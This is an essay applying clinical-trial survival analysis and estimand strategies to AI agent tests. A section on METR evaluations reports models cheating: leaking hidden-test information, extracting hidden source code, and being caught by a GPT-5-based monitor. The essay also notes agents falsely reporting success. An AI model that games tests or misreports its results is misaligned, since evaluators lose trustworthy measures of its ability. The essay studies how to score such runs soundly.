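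The cumulative incidence can be too low if the tester treats an ending as a competing event when the agent could still fail afterwards. The study of loss to follow-up, which concerned women at risk of HIV, treated leaving the study as a competing event. But a woman who leaves can still acquire HIV, so the study's cumulative incidence covers only infections during follow-up. Similarly, an agent may keep working after its logging program crashes, and a tester who treats the crash as a competing event will miss any unapproved deletion that comes later.

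### When the agent finishes the job

In many agent tests, the most important competing event is task completion. Completion shouldn't be part of a composite failure, because an agent that finished every job by step 12 would then have an event-free survival of zero. Censoring the run when the agent finishes is an easier mistake to make.

Hospital researchers face the same problem when patients go home. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* describes a hypothetical study of the risk that patients with COVID-19 pneumonia will need a ventilator or die in hospital within 28 days. Observation ends when a patient goes home, and censoring the patient at that point makes the risk look too high. *Informative Censoring* adds that younger and healthier patients may go home earlier. Kaplan–Meier would then shift their weight to the older and sicker patients who remain.

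For agents, easy jobs often finish first. Suppose the database agent does 1,000 jobs, 500 easy and 500 hard. It makes an unapproved deletion in 4% of the easy jobs and finishes the rest at step 10. It makes one in 20% of the hard jobs by step 10, and in 20% of the remaining hard jobs by step 20.

In the first ten steps, 20 easy runs fail and the other 480 finish, while 100 hard runs fail and 400 continue. Another 80 hard runs fail by step 20, so 200 of the 1,000 runs fail, or 20%. If the tester censors the finished runs, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival to step 20 is 0.88 × 0.80 = 0.704, which implies that almost 30% fail. This applies the 20% failure rate of the remaining hard runs to the 480 easy runs that had already finished, which adds 96 failures that never happened.

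The tester can correct this by keeping each finished run in the calculation until the horizon and counting it as not failed. The second period then has 80 failures among 880 runs, and the estimate is 0.88 × 0.909 = 0.80, the correct value. *How to handle mortality when investigating length of hospital stay* used the same method for 410 high-risk pneumonia patients, with discharge as the event of interest and death as the competing event. About 20% died in hospital by day 14. When the researchers recorded the patients who died as still in hospital on day 30, the longest stay they considered, the estimated chance of discharge equalled the cumulative incidence. Censoring them at death made the estimate considerably higher.

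Khanal and colleagues set the onset of a meltdown to infinity in runs without one, which has the same effect. The log doesn't support infinity as a prediction, but the value is correct for counting how many runs have a meltdown before they end.

Agents often report success when they have made no progress, so the tester should check whether the agent really finished. Counting false reports as completions would hide the wasted runs. A fuller list of outcomes would separate correct work, incorrect work, quitting, timeouts and unapproved deletions.

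### Why an agent that quits early can look safe

The while-running strategy gives the cumulative incidence of failure. It counts failures correctly, but an agent can get a low figure by not working for long. In the example below, the quitting agent is more likely to fail at each step than the persistent agent, which rarely quits.

| | Persistent agent | Quitting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing at each step | 2% | 3% |
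| Chance of quitting at each step | 1% | 12% |
| Failed by step 20 | 30% | 19% |
| Quit by step 20 | 15% | 77% |
| Still working after step 20 | 54% | 4% |

The quitting agent causes fewer failures (unapproved deletions) per job started, which is an advantage if a person takes over whenever it quits. But if users restart it each time and its hazard stays at 3% per step, it will fail in 46% of 20-step jobs.

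Deng and colleagues explain that while-running results can differ between treatments because the treatments change the hazard of the outcome, the hazard of the intercurrent event, or both. They separate the two effects with a hypothetical scenario in which both groups have the control group's hazard of the intercurrent event. If the quitting agent quit at the persistent agent's rate of 1% per step, it would fail in 42% of runs, compared with 30% for the persistent agent. This calculation assumes that the agent's hazard of failure would stay the same if it quit less often, which is wrong if the agent tends to quit when it is about to fail.

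The choice of strategy made little difference in the trial that Deng and colleagues used as an example, which compared the diabetes drug liraglutide with a placebo in 9,340 patients. The outcome was a heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular disease, and death from another cause was the competing event. Of the patients on liraglutide, 13.0% had the outcome and 2.9% died of something else first, compared with 14.9% and 2.8% on the placebo. Since the competing deaths were rare and about equally common in both groups, the drug's advantage was 1.8 percentage points without them and 1.7 with them. Agents can differ far more in how often they time out, as they did on Terminal-Bench.

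The FDA advises researchers who use the while-on-treatment strategy to also report when the intercurrent events occurred. A drug may improve patients' results while they take it but also make them stop sooner, and both effects matter to the patient. For the agent that quits, a tester would report the 19% with a curve showing how many runs had ended by each step.

### What does censoring at the event estimate?

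Rufibach uses cancer trials to show how censoring can serve two estimands. Researchers want to know how long a tumour takes to grow, but some patients die first. If the researchers count death as an event, they measure progression-free survival, a composite of tumour growth and death. If they treat death as a competing event, they measure how many patients' tumours grow before the patients die. They can also ask the hypothetical question of when the tumours would have grown if the patients had not died.

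For both the competing-event question and the hypothetical one, researchers can start by censoring patients at death to estimate the hazard of tumour growth among those still alive. They then turn this hazard into a probability differently for each question. The competing-event question requires the cumulative incidence, because a plain Kaplan–Meier curve is biased. Researchers can use Kaplan–Meier for the hypothetical question, but only if the patients who died would otherwise have had the same risk of tumour growth as those who lived. A report that says only that patients "were censored at death" doesn't show which question the researchers meant to answer.

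Rufibach places the competing-event question under ICH's "while on treatment" strategy because the question concerns what happens before either event. Fang and Jin reject this label because ICH's definition suits outcomes that researchers can measure when a patient stops treatment. If the tumour hasn't grown by then, researchers have no growth time to measure.

Fang and Jin also suggest two other questions that researchers might have in mind when they say "while on treatment". One is what would happen if patients took no treatment after stopping the drug. The other is how a fixed number of months on the drug compares with no treatment. For an agent, a tester could ask the second question by comparing jobs where a person takes over after exactly ten steps with jobs the person does alone. This differs from counting failures before the agent quits, because the tester, not the agent, decides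 when the agent stops.

The assumptions behind the reported probability matter more than its name. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* notes that researchers have interpreted one minus the Kaplan–Meier estimate as the risk in an ideal world without the competing events. This interpretation requires the events to be independent. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* points out that the cumulative incidence does not require this untestable assumption.

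Fang and Jin also show how researchers can combine several strategies. In a trial that measures deaths from lung cancer, they might keep following patients who stop the drug, treat deaths from other causes as competing events, and ask what would have happened without rescue medication. In a test of the database agent, a tester might treat completion as a competing event and count a stall as a failure. The probability of failure would then be the share of jobs in which the agent stalls or makes an unapproved deletion before it finishes.

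### How METR scores unfinished and cheating runs

METR's time horizon is based on success rates rather than times to failure, but METR still has to decide how to score runs that are incomplete or that succeeded by cheating. In *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (2025), METR plots each model's time horizon against the number of tokens used and counts runs that are unfinished at a given token count as failures. With this composite strategy, each point is based on the share of runs that had succeeded by then, which is the cumulative incidence of success.

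METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget up to then, and found that tokens beyond the first 5 million helped only modestly. It concluded that a larger budget was unlikely to help much. Counting runs still unfinished at 32 million tokens as failures therefore probably didn't understate the model's ability by much.

The plot is less reliable as a guide to smaller budgets. Some models' scores rise at the end because the agent gets a reminder to submit its work when it is almost out of tokens. An agent with a real limit of 5 million tokens would get the reminder just before 5 million, and might then submit a solution that was already good enough. In the plot, the same agent would still be working at 5 million, so METR would count the run as a failure.

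Cheating doesn't end a run, but it changes what a passing score means, so it fits ICH's definition of an intercurrent event. METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to search 385 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, and human reviewers judged that the agent had cheated in 14 of them. METR scored those 14 runs, less than 4% of the total, as failures. This gave a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, about 30% lower than the 3 hours 50 minutes it would have been if METR had scored them as successes.

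The choice mattered much more when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested using the same agent software. Some of the model's submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating runs | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
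|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 2 h 42 min | 11.3 h (95% interval 5–40 h) |
| Count as successes | 3 h 50 min | over 270 h |
| Discard | – | 71 h (95% interval 13–11,400 h) |

Counting cheating as a failure is the composite strategy and METR's standard practice. Counting it as a success is the treatment-policy strategy, because the tester uses the final score regardless of how the agent got it. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about the model. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

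For someone who needs the work done within the rules, cheating is a failure even if the model could have solved the task honestly. Someone who wants to know what the model is capable of is asking how often it would succeed if it couldn't cheat. The estimate is 11.3 hours if every cheating run would otherwise have failed, and over 270 hours if every one would have succeeded. The answer is probably between the two. METR could narrow the range by closing the loopholes and running those tasks again.

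METR believed, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, which makes the highest figure implausible. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. If some of the runs that now cheat would succeed honestly under clearer rules, the 11.3-hour figure might rise without any change to the model.

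## Can the runs that ended early be left out?

Leaving out the runs that ended early gives a result that describes only the runs that turned out not to end early, though it looks neutral because it counts the omitted runs neither as failures nor as successes. For Agent A, it removes 440 of the 2,000 runs. Of the other 1,560, 734 (0.471) reach step 30 without failing. That fraction is not the answer to any of the questions posed so far. Survival to step 30 would be 0.427 without early endings, 0.587 of the runs never fail, and 0.367 neither fail nor end early.

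The error can go in either direction. The last two columns below show the two cases that fit Agent A's log equally well.

| After step | Early endings left out | True curve if only struggling runs end early | True curve if all runs are alike and end early at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.615 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 20 | 0.526 | 0.530 | 0.602 |
| 30 | 0.471 | 0.427 | 0.539 |

At step 10, the estimate is too low whether the missing runs were struggling or were like the rest, because all 440 had reached that step without failing. At step 30, it is too low if they were like the rest, but too high if they were struggling, because 320 of them would have failed by then.

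Statisticians call this method complete-case analysis. *Analyzing Left-Truncated Samples with the Cox Model*, which deals with missing patient characteristics, explains that it wastes data but gives sound results if the excluded cases are a random subset. Runs that end early aren't a random subset, even when pure chance ends them. A run that fails at step 3 can't time out at step 12, so the runs that end early are always ones that had already lasted a while. Complete-case analysis is wrong even in the last column of the table, where Kaplan–Meier would be correct.

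Leaving runs out is safer if they ended before the agent did anything. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test of very long software tasks, excluded 220 of 746 failed attempts from its analysis of why agents fail. In 141 of them, the test software or the environment broke down before the agent's first action. Excluding these 141 is harmless unless some tasks cause more breakdowns than others. The other 79 had logs too unclear to classify. Of the remaining 526 failures, 73% were timeouts or code that didn't work. With the 79 unclear cases included, that share could be from 63% to 77%.

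Rerunning a stopped run from scratch can have the same effect as leaving it out. If a tester reran each of Agent A's stopped runs until an attempt failed or reached step 30, and each new attempt was as likely to struggle as the first, survival would again be 0.471. *MorpheusAI* (2026), which tested agents that build virtual tissue models, limited this problem by rerunning only infrastructure failures and counting timeouts as results. Of its 600 runs, 4 reached the four-hour limit.

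### Outputs that are cut off

Nagpal (2025), in *Estimation of Language Model Generation Length under a Context Window*, studied the same problem, where the event is the end of a model's reply. The prompt and reply share a limited number of tokens. If the limit is 512 tokens and the prompt takes up 300, the reply breaks off after 212. Nagpal estimated the share of replies that would be no longer than 256 tokens if nothing cut them off, first for a toy set of eight replies and then for a large set of chat conversations.

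| Treatment of cut-off replies | Toy set | Chat data, training part | Chat data, test part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 3/3 = 1.0 | 0.601 | 0.653 |
| Counted as complete | 7/8 = 0.875 | 0.527 | 0.598 |
| Kaplan–Meier | 0.453 | 0.480 | 0.466 |
| True share | unknown | 0.491 | 0.491 |

Only three of the eight toy replies are complete, and all three are short, so leaving out the rest gives an estimated share of short replies of 100%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 1 − 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 = 0.453, because the three complete replies end when eight, six and four replies are still under observation. With so few replies, this estimate is very rough.

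The chat data are a better test because Nagpal cut the replies off artificially and their full lengths are known. Leaving out the cut-off replies overstates the share of short ones by 11 and 16 percentage points, while Kaplan–Meier is off by 1 and 2.5. Kaplan–Meier assumes that prompt length is unrelated to reply length. Its estimates are slightly too low, as they would be if long prompts tended to get short replies.

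Some agent studies leave out runs in similar ways. Topol's medians cover only the requests that succeeded, and Raghu and colleagues excluded the runs that ended in parse errors.

### Comparing two models

When a tester compares models, the runs left out can differ from one model to the next. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) gave agents 200 multiple-choice questions to answer with a chemistry simulator, with a limit of 24 steps. In more than 60% of their failures, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models hit this limit after they had already settled on an answer. Mid-range GPT models, which tended to answer too soon, hit it in less than 10% of theirs. Gemini Flash 3 hit the limit without a final answer on 117 of the 200 questions.

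Suppose an Opus agent and a GPT agent each get 140 questions right and fail 60, and none of the correct runs hit the limit. Leaving out the runs that hit the limit would remove more than 36 of Opus's failures and fewer than 6 of GPT's. This would raise their success rates from 70% to above 85% for Opus and about 72% for GPT.

Time limits can also help and hurt the same system. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) describes a language model that invents learning algorithms and tests them at three levels, with time limits of 20 minutes, 80 minutes and 12 hours per test. The researchers compared versions that each used only one level. When tests ran slowly, the versions with the two shorter limits lost about half of their results, which made the 12-hour version look better. But a separate 96-hour limit on the whole search cut short four of that version's six runs with one type of algorithm, leaving it fewer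 candidates to choose from.

### The principal stratum strategy

A fair comparison could use only the cases in which neither model's run would have ended early, which is called the principal stratum strategy. *Principal Stratum Strategy* (Bornkamp, Rufibach and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of siponimod, a drug that slows disability in multiple sclerosis. Researchers wanted to know whether it also helps patients who have no relapses, but siponimod itself prevents relapses. The relapse-free patients on siponimod therefore include some who would have relapsed on the placebo, so as a group they may be sicker than the relapse-free patients on the placebo. A fair comparison would include only patients who would have no relapses on either siponimod or the placebo.

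Suppose models J and K each attempt the same 1,000 database jobs once, with a horizon of 20 steps and a time limit. A run fails if the model makes an unapproved deletion. For now, assume that a model always does the same thing on the same job.

| | K reaches step 20 | K times out |
|---|---|---|
| **J reaches step 20** | 500 jobs: J fails on 50, K on 75 | 300 jobs: J fails on 120 |
| **J times out** | 100 jobs: K fails on 15 | 100 jobs |

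If the tester drops each model's timeouts, J fails on 170 of its 800 remaining jobs (the top row), or 21%, and K fails on 90 of its 600 (the left column), or 15%, which makes K look safer. On the 500 jobs that both models carry through to step 20, J fails on 10% and K on 15%. J's overall rate is higher than K's because it includes 300 difficult jobs on which K timed out.

The FDA warns against comparing patients according to the events that actually happened to them, because the two groups may contain different kinds of patients. Deng and colleagues' software package for the principal stratum strategy still makes this kind of comparison when it adjusts for patient characteristics. It compares the patients on each treatment who had no intercurrent event on that treatment. They call the result a "pseudo-estimand" and warn that it may have no causal meaning if the two groups differ systematically.

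Failures complicate the choice of jobs. If the tester stops J's run after an unapproved deletion at step 3, nobody learns whether it would have timed out at step 15, and the run counts as uninterrupted only because it failed so soon. Bornkamp and colleagues warn of the same problem in trials where patients can die before the intercurrent event would have happened. In a sandbox, the tester can let the run continue after the first failure and record any later timeout, as the table above assumes.

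The tester also has to choose how long a job must go without ending early to be included. Deng and colleagues allow the stratum at each time t to include everyone who has no intercurrent event up to t. A job that times out at step 12 would then count at step 10 but not at step 15. If difficult jobs dropped out this way, the survival curve could rise even though no failed run had recovered. Using the same jobs at every step avoids this.

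### Nobody can see which patients belong

Frangakis and Rubin introduced the term "principal stratification" in 2002. Stensrud and Dukes (2021), in *Translating questions to estimands in randomized clinical trials with intercurrent events*, trace the idea to earlier work by Robins on patients who would survive under either treatment, though Robins doubted the idea had much practical use. Stensrud and Dukes's main objection, which Hernán and colleagues share, is that nobody can identify the patients in the stratum. The stratum might even be empty.

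Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing the principal stratum strategy for intercurrent events with survival outcomes*, illustrate the difficulty with a trial that gave 732 patients with kidney cancer either interferon alone or interferon plus bevacizumab. Many stopped treatment. A patient who continued on interferon alone might also have continued on the combination, or might have stopped because of the added side effects. Researchers often assume that nobody would stop on the milder treatment but continue on the harsher one. Under that assumption, every patient who continued on the combination would also have continued on interferon alone, and so belongs to the stratum. The patients who continued on interferon alone are still a mixture of those who belong to the stratum and those who don't.

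In the example with J and K, the corresponding assumption is that K times out on every job where J does, but on 100 jobs J times out and K doesn't. Another common assumption, principal ignorability, would require J's failure rate on the jobs it carries through to be the same whether or not K times out. That rate is 10% when K doesn't time out and 40% when it does. A tester who runs both models on every job can find out that both assumptions are false, but researchers in an ordinary trial can't.

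Statisticians disagree about whether the strategy is worth using. In a panel discussion at the *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen criticised its use to study how an HIV vaccine affects people who would be infected whether or not they were vaccinated, because nobody knows who those people are. Devan Mehrotra, who had used the strategy for the main analysis of a vaccine trial, defended it.

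Dawid and Didelez (2012) raise a deeper objection in *Imagine a Can Opener*. They argue that if people's reactions are partly random, it doesn't make sense to ask which stratum a person belongs to. They accept the strategy only when something measurable before treatment determines the reaction, which they consider rare.

This objection applies to single runs of an agent, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose J times out on half of its attempts at a job, and so does K. The share of attempts in which neither would time out could be anything from zero to one half, depending on how one pairs J's attempts with K's. No experiment can determine this share, because no attempt by K corresponds to a particular attempt by J. Repeating J's attempt with the same random choices doesn't help, since those choices have no equivalent in K.

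The chance of an early ending on a given task, by contrast, is a property of the task and the model, and a tester can estimate it by repeating the task. For some tasks, it seems to be high. In *AutoLab* (2026), a set of research and engineering tasks, the open model Kimi K2.6 timed out in all three attempts at one task after 2 to 11 steps. Showing that the chance is low takes many more attempts. After three attempts without an early ending, the upper limit on the chance is 63% at 95% confidence, and after 30 it is still almost 10%.

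### A case of three tasks

Suppose J and K each attempt three tasks 100 times, and their behaviour now varies between attempts.

| Task | J's early endings | K's early endings | J's failures in other runs | K's failures in other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | 0 | 0 | 10 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Large database | 0 | 80 | 40 of 100 | 2 of 20 |
| Slow tool | 50 | 50 | 10 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
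| Total | 50 | 130 | 60 of 250 (24%) | 32 of 170 (19%) |

If a tester keeps only the tasks that both models almost always carry through, only the short list remains. J fails on 10% of attempts at it and K on 15%, although the totals make K look safer. The short-list comparison uses every attempt at that task, so it doesn't depend on which attempts ended early.

The tester could instead keep all three tasks and weight each by the chance that one attempt by each model would both avoid an early ending. The weights are 1 for the short list, 0.2 for the large database and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the slow tool. J then fails on 15.9% and K on 16.9%:

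J: (1 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.20)/1.45 = 0.159

K: (1 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.30)/1.45 = 0.169

This uses more of the data but brings back part of the original problem. K's 20 uninterrupted attempts on the large database may be the ones that went well from the start, so their 10% failure rate is weak evidence about the other 80.

*Weakening assumptions in the evaluation of treatment effects in longitudinal randomized trials* (Baklicharov, Van Lancker and Vansteelandt, 2025) proposes a way to use the interrupted cases too. It pairs similar patients from the two groups and compares each pair at the last time before either has an intercurrent event. A tester could pair attempts at the same task and, if K times out after step 9, check whether either model had failed by step 9. This comparison can help show whether the models differ, but not how often they fail within 20 steps. Baklicharov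 and colleagues warn that some selection bias can remain, though it was usually small in their simulations.

It is best to choose which tasks to keep using one set of attempts, then compare the models on new attempts at those tasks. Otherwise a task may qualify because of a few lucky attempts. The FDA describes a similar design for drug trials, in which researchers first give patients the treatment to find out who tolerates it, then randomly assign those who do to the treatment or the control.

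### Who can use the answer?

The 10% and 15% figures are useful to someone with only short lists to clean up. They can also help a developer find out whether K's lower overall failure rate comes from more careful work or from timing out on the difficult jobs. Someone with a large database learns nothing from them, even though the models differ most on large databases.

The more models a tester compares, the fewer tasks all of them carry through. If each of ten models carries through 90% of the tasks, independently of the others, all ten carry through only 35%. A leaderboard restricted to those tasks would rank the models mainly on easy work, and adding an eleventh model could change the order of the first ten. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* warns that results for a small or empty stratum may be of unclear use for decisions. The FDA recommends reporting the stratum's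 share of patients along with the result. The corresponding share would be 50% of the jobs in the first example with J and K, and one task in three in the second.

Before choosing a model, users also need to know whether a new job belongs to the stratum. Stensrud and Dukes prefer to define groups by characteristics that researchers can observe before treatment. For example, a tester could compare J and K on databases with fewer than 500 records, include every run, and state a rule for handling those that end early.

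## How should a target be chosen, tested and reported?

A second invented agent, B, also makes 2,000 runs. None ends early, and 1,000 reach step 30 without failing, so B's survival to step 30 is 0.50 whichever strategy the tester uses for early endings. Agent A's figure changes with the strategy, so the choice of strategy determines which agent scores higher.

| Treatment of A's 440 early endings | A | B | Better agent |
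|---|---|---|---|
| Count the run as never failing (while-running) | 0.587 | 0.50 | A |
| Restart with an empty context and keep counting (treatment policy) | 0.547 | 0.50 | A |
| Censor and use Kaplan–Meier | 0.539 | 0.50 | A |
| Leave the run out | 0.471 | 0.50 | B |
| Ask what would have happened without the ending (hypothetical) | 0.427 | 0.50 | B |
| Count the ending as a failure (composite) | 0.367 | 0.50 | B |

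Someone who calculates all six figures first can choose whichever one favors the agent they prefer. ICH warns researchers not to let the available data or the method of analysis determine the estimand.

### Starting from the decision

Hernán and colleagues advise specifying the plan before the intercurrent events. For an agent test, this means writing down who will use the agent, under what limits, and what happens when a run stops. These details often settle which strategy to use for the intercurrent events.

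A company buying a finished product, including its restart rules, should look at the treatment-policy figure and buy A. But if its staff have to redo every job that A abandons, an early ending is nearly as bad for them as a failure, and B does better on the composite figure. ICH suggests reporting a separate result for the intercurrent event alongside a treatment-policy result, such as the share of patients who needed extra medication. A buyer could likewise ask how often the agent had to restart.

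For a developer who wants to build on one of the two models, the hypothetical figure is more useful, and B does better on it. The best argument against this choice comes from Hernán and colleagues, who see little use in estimating the effect of a treatment nobody would follow, such as taking a drug regardless of serious side effects. An agent that is never allowed to give up is a similar case. Giving up is also part of the model's behaviour, so a developer has good reason to remove only outside interruptions, such as server faults, and to count giving up against the model.

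The hypothetical figure is useful only if the tester can estimate it. If nobody saved the stopped runs and the log doesn't show why they stopped, a treatment-policy figure may be the only reliable one. ICH recommends that researchers in this position also report the estimate they would have preferred and discuss its limitations.

The choice is harder for a safety limit. Suppose a company lets A work unattended for as many steps as possible, provided that no more than 40% of runs make an unapproved deletion. (A real company would want a far lower figure, but the reasoning is the same.) With early endings as usual, 37% of A's runs have failed by step 20 and 41% by step 30, so the limit under the while-running strategy is 20 steps. Without early endings, 47% would have failed by step 20, so the limit under the hypothetical strategy is only 10.

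The 20-step limit is correct as long as something keeps stopping A's struggling runs. If the company raises the token budget, more of those runs will continue, and the limit may no longer hold. The hypothetical strategy is therefore better when the causes of early endings might change. If the tester can't estimate the hypothetical figure, the composite strategy gives a cautious substitute. By step 20, 59% of A's runs have failed or ended early, a figure that can only overstate the failures.

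A developer may also want to show that a new version is no less safe than the old one. ICH points out that two groups of patients can look more alike once they have stopped their assigned drugs or started other ones, which makes the treatment-policy strategy less suitable for showing that two drugs are equivalent. Suppose the old version fails on 10% of jobs and the new one on 20%, but both pass half their jobs to the same substitute, which fails on 5%. The two systems then fail on 7.5% and 12.5% of jobs, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5 even though the new version is no safer.

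### Several strategies in one evaluation

One evaluation can use different strategies for different endings. Suppose the tester's server sometimes crashes, the database agent sometimes gives up, and the software resets the agent's context whenever it fills up. The tester could use the hypothetical strategy for crashes, the composite strategy for giving up and the treatment-policy strategy for resets. The target is then the share of runs in which the agent would get through 30 steps without making an unapproved deletion or giving up, if the server never crashed and resets happened as needed.

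If the tester censors runs at a crash, the assumption behind the censoring must cover giving up as well as unapproved deletions. Bratton and colleagues state it for the combined outcome, so a crash must carry no information about when the agent would first have done either. This assumption could fail, because an agent about to give up may send the same command over and over, which could overload the server and cause a crash.

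The resets matter even though the tester keeps counting after them. A reset can make an agent lose the instruction not to delete records. If reloading the files after a reset also makes a crash more likely, resets contribute to both crashes and failures, so a tester who weights the surviving runs to make up for the crashed ones has to include resets in the weights.

Olarte Parra and colleagues show that the order of events within a step matters too. If a reset can cause a crash in the same step, the estimated chance of a crash at step 12 has to account for whether a reset happened at step 12. If instead a brief server fault triggers a reset by filling the context with error messages, the estimated chance of a fault at step 12 should use only resets from earlier steps.

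They tested this with simulated trials of 2,000 patients, in which rescue medication corresponded to the crash and stopping the drug to the reset. Comparing only the patients who never had rescue medication always gave a biased answer. Every version of the weighting worked when the two events didn't affect each other, but when they did, weighting was unbiased only if it used the events in the right order. A tester therefore needs timestamps precise enough to show which event came first.

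A hidden cause of both context resets and server crashes doesn't always bias the result. For example, long outputs might fill the context and also overload the server. Including resets in the weights corrects for this if long outputs affect failure only through resets. If runs with long outputs also have more unapproved deletions even without a reset, the tester has to record output length as well. Resuming crashed runs from a saved state avoids most of these assumptions.

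### Best and worst cases

A sensitivity analysis keeps the tester's chosen question fixed and shows how far the answer depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm. Comparing A's 0.427 with its 0.367 is not a sensitivity analysis, because the two figures answer different questions. ICH calls such additional results supplementary analyses and gives them less weight.

For the hypothetical question, a tester with only A's log knows only that A's survival without early endings is between 0.367, if all 440 stopped runs would have failed, and 0.587, if none would have. B's 0.50 lies between these bounds, so the tester can't tell from the log alone which agent is better.

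The tester can then work out the tipping point, which is the share of A's stopped runs that would have to reach step 30 for the two agents to be equal. A needs 1,000 runs to reach step 30 and already has 734, so 266 of the 440 stopped runs, or 60%, would have to get there. Using Kaplan–Meier amounts to assuming that 78% would, which is why A appears to win. The true share in the invented example is 27%.

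A's lead stops being statistically significant well before the tipping point. Under Kaplan–Meier, A is ahead by 3.9 points, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 7.1. If about 75% of the stopped runs would have reached step 30, instead of 78%, the interval would include zero. Medical researchers often use this stricter definition of the tipping point, the point where significance is lost.

### Varying the hazard after a run stops

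A tester can guess how much the hazard of the stopped runs differed from that of the runs that continued, instead of guessing how many stopped runs would have survived. *Relaxing the independent censoring assumption in the Cox proportional hazards model* treats the unseen failure times as missing data and fills them in using a change in the hazard that the researcher sets. The researcher can't estimate the size of this change from the data, and so tries a range of values.

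Oodally, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints*, multiply the hazard after censoring by a number δ. The chance of surviving the remaining time is then the usual chance raised to the power δ:

S_stopped = S_continued^δ

Among A's runs that continue after step 10, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the chance of reaching step 30 is 0.86 × 0.895, or 0.77. A run that stopped after step 10 therefore has a 0.77^δ chance of reaching step 30, and one that stopped after step 20 has a 0.895^δ chance. With δ = 2, for example, 237 of the 400 runs that stopped after step 10 and 32 of the 40 that stopped after step 20 would reach step 30.

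| Assumption about the stopped runs | δ | Would have reached step 30 | A's survival to step 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never fail | 0 | 440 | 0.587 |
| Half the hazard of the runs that continued | 0.5 | 389 | 0.561 |
| The same hazard (Kaplan–Meier) | 1 | 344 | 0.539 |
| Just over twice the hazard, level with B | 2.05 | 266 | 0.500 |
| Three times the hazard | 3 | 211 | 0.473 |
| The truth in the invented example | about 5.4 | 120 | 0.427 |
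| They fail at once | infinite | 0 | 0.367 |

The tester can use different values of δ for different runs. Law and Jackson (2015) note in *Time-to-event studies* that researchers can apply the change to only some of the censored patients. A tester might keep δ at 1 for runs that ended because of a power cut and vary it only for runs in which the agent gave up.

*Reference‐based sensitivity analysis for time‐to‐event data* (Atkinson, Kenward and colleagues, 2019) describes alternatives that don't require a number. Under "last hazard carried forward", each patient keeps the hazard they had when they were censored. A's hazard was 30% in the first period and 14% in the second. If the stopped runs had kept those rates, 230 would have reached step 30, and A's survival would be 0.482, below B's. Under "jump to reference", a patient who leaves the new treatment takes on the hazard of the comparison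 group. This would suit a run that the provider hands over to another model whose hazard the tester has measured.

### Is the tipping point plausible?

A tipping point is useful only if the tester can judge whether the true value is likely to lie beyond it. This is easy if A's log records the warning sign. All the stopped runs had the sign, and half of the runs that continued despite having it failed in the second period. That corresponds to a δ of about 4.6, far above the tipping point of 2.05, so A's lead isn't credible.

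If the log doesn't record the sign, the tester can resume a random tenth of the stopped runs. If 12 of the 44 resumed runs reached step 30, the 95% interval for the share would be roughly 16% to 42%, which excludes the 60% that A needs for a tie.

Medical researchers usually have to rely on general knowledge to judge how patients who left a trial early would have fared, and they can disagree. The CodeBreaK 200 trial found that the lung cancer drug sotorasib reduced the hazard of tumour growth or death by 34% compared with docetaxel, an older drug. But 13% of the docetaxel group never received their drug, compared with 1% of the sotorasib group, and most of these untreated patients soon left the trial. The FDA calculated that the result would no longer hold if the docetaxel patients who left early had a hazard 55% lower than the other docetaxel patients. Sotorasib's manufacturer thought the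 FDA's assumptions favoured docetaxel too much.

Oodally and colleagues reconstructed the data from the published curves and also arrived at 55%. They point out that, at that value, the early leavers would have had a hazard about a third lower than the patients on sotorasib (0.45/0.66 = 0.68), which is improbable because few better treatments existed. Yet they found that the result tips if just 5 of about 21 early leavers remained free of tumour growth until the end of the study. The resulting change in the survival curve didn't look excessive to them, and they say it may support the FDA's doubts. The same analysis can therefore look reassuring or worrying depending on whether the assumption is expressed as a change in hazard or as a number of patients. Before seeing the results, a tester should decide which values would be plausible, as Oodally and colleagues recommend.

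A tester can also check an assumption on runs whose later course is known. Atkinson and colleagues did this with a trial of 1,018 heart patients that compared drug treatment with angioplasty, a procedure to widen the arteries. In the drug group, 27% later had an angioplasty but stayed in follow-up. The researchers cut off these patients' records at the first such procedure and filled in the rest using the angioplasty group's hazard. The result was consistent with what had happened. For agents, a tester could give some runs a long time limit, cut off their logs at the normal limit, and see which value of δ gives results closest to the known outcomes.

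### Narrower bounds

The worst and best cases often give a range too wide to be useful, so statisticians have looked for modest assumptions that narrow it. The simplest assumption is that stopped runs do no better than runs that continue. A's upper bound then falls from 0.587 to the Kaplan–Meier figure of 0.539. This still doesn't separate A from B, but it would if B's survival were 0.55.

Wang and colleagues assume a limit on how long patients survive on average after they drop out. In some lung cancer trials, for example, patients rarely live more than two to five months after leaving. The lower bound on average survival assumes that everyone who drops out dies at once, and the upper bound assumes that they survive up to the limit on average. For A, the bounds on the average number of steps without a failure are 4.2 steps apart if nothing is known about the stopped runs except that counting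 ends at step 30. If the tester can justify a limit of eight further steps on average, the gap falls to 440 × 8/2,000, or 1.8 steps. If the limit is too low, the true average can lie above the upper bound.

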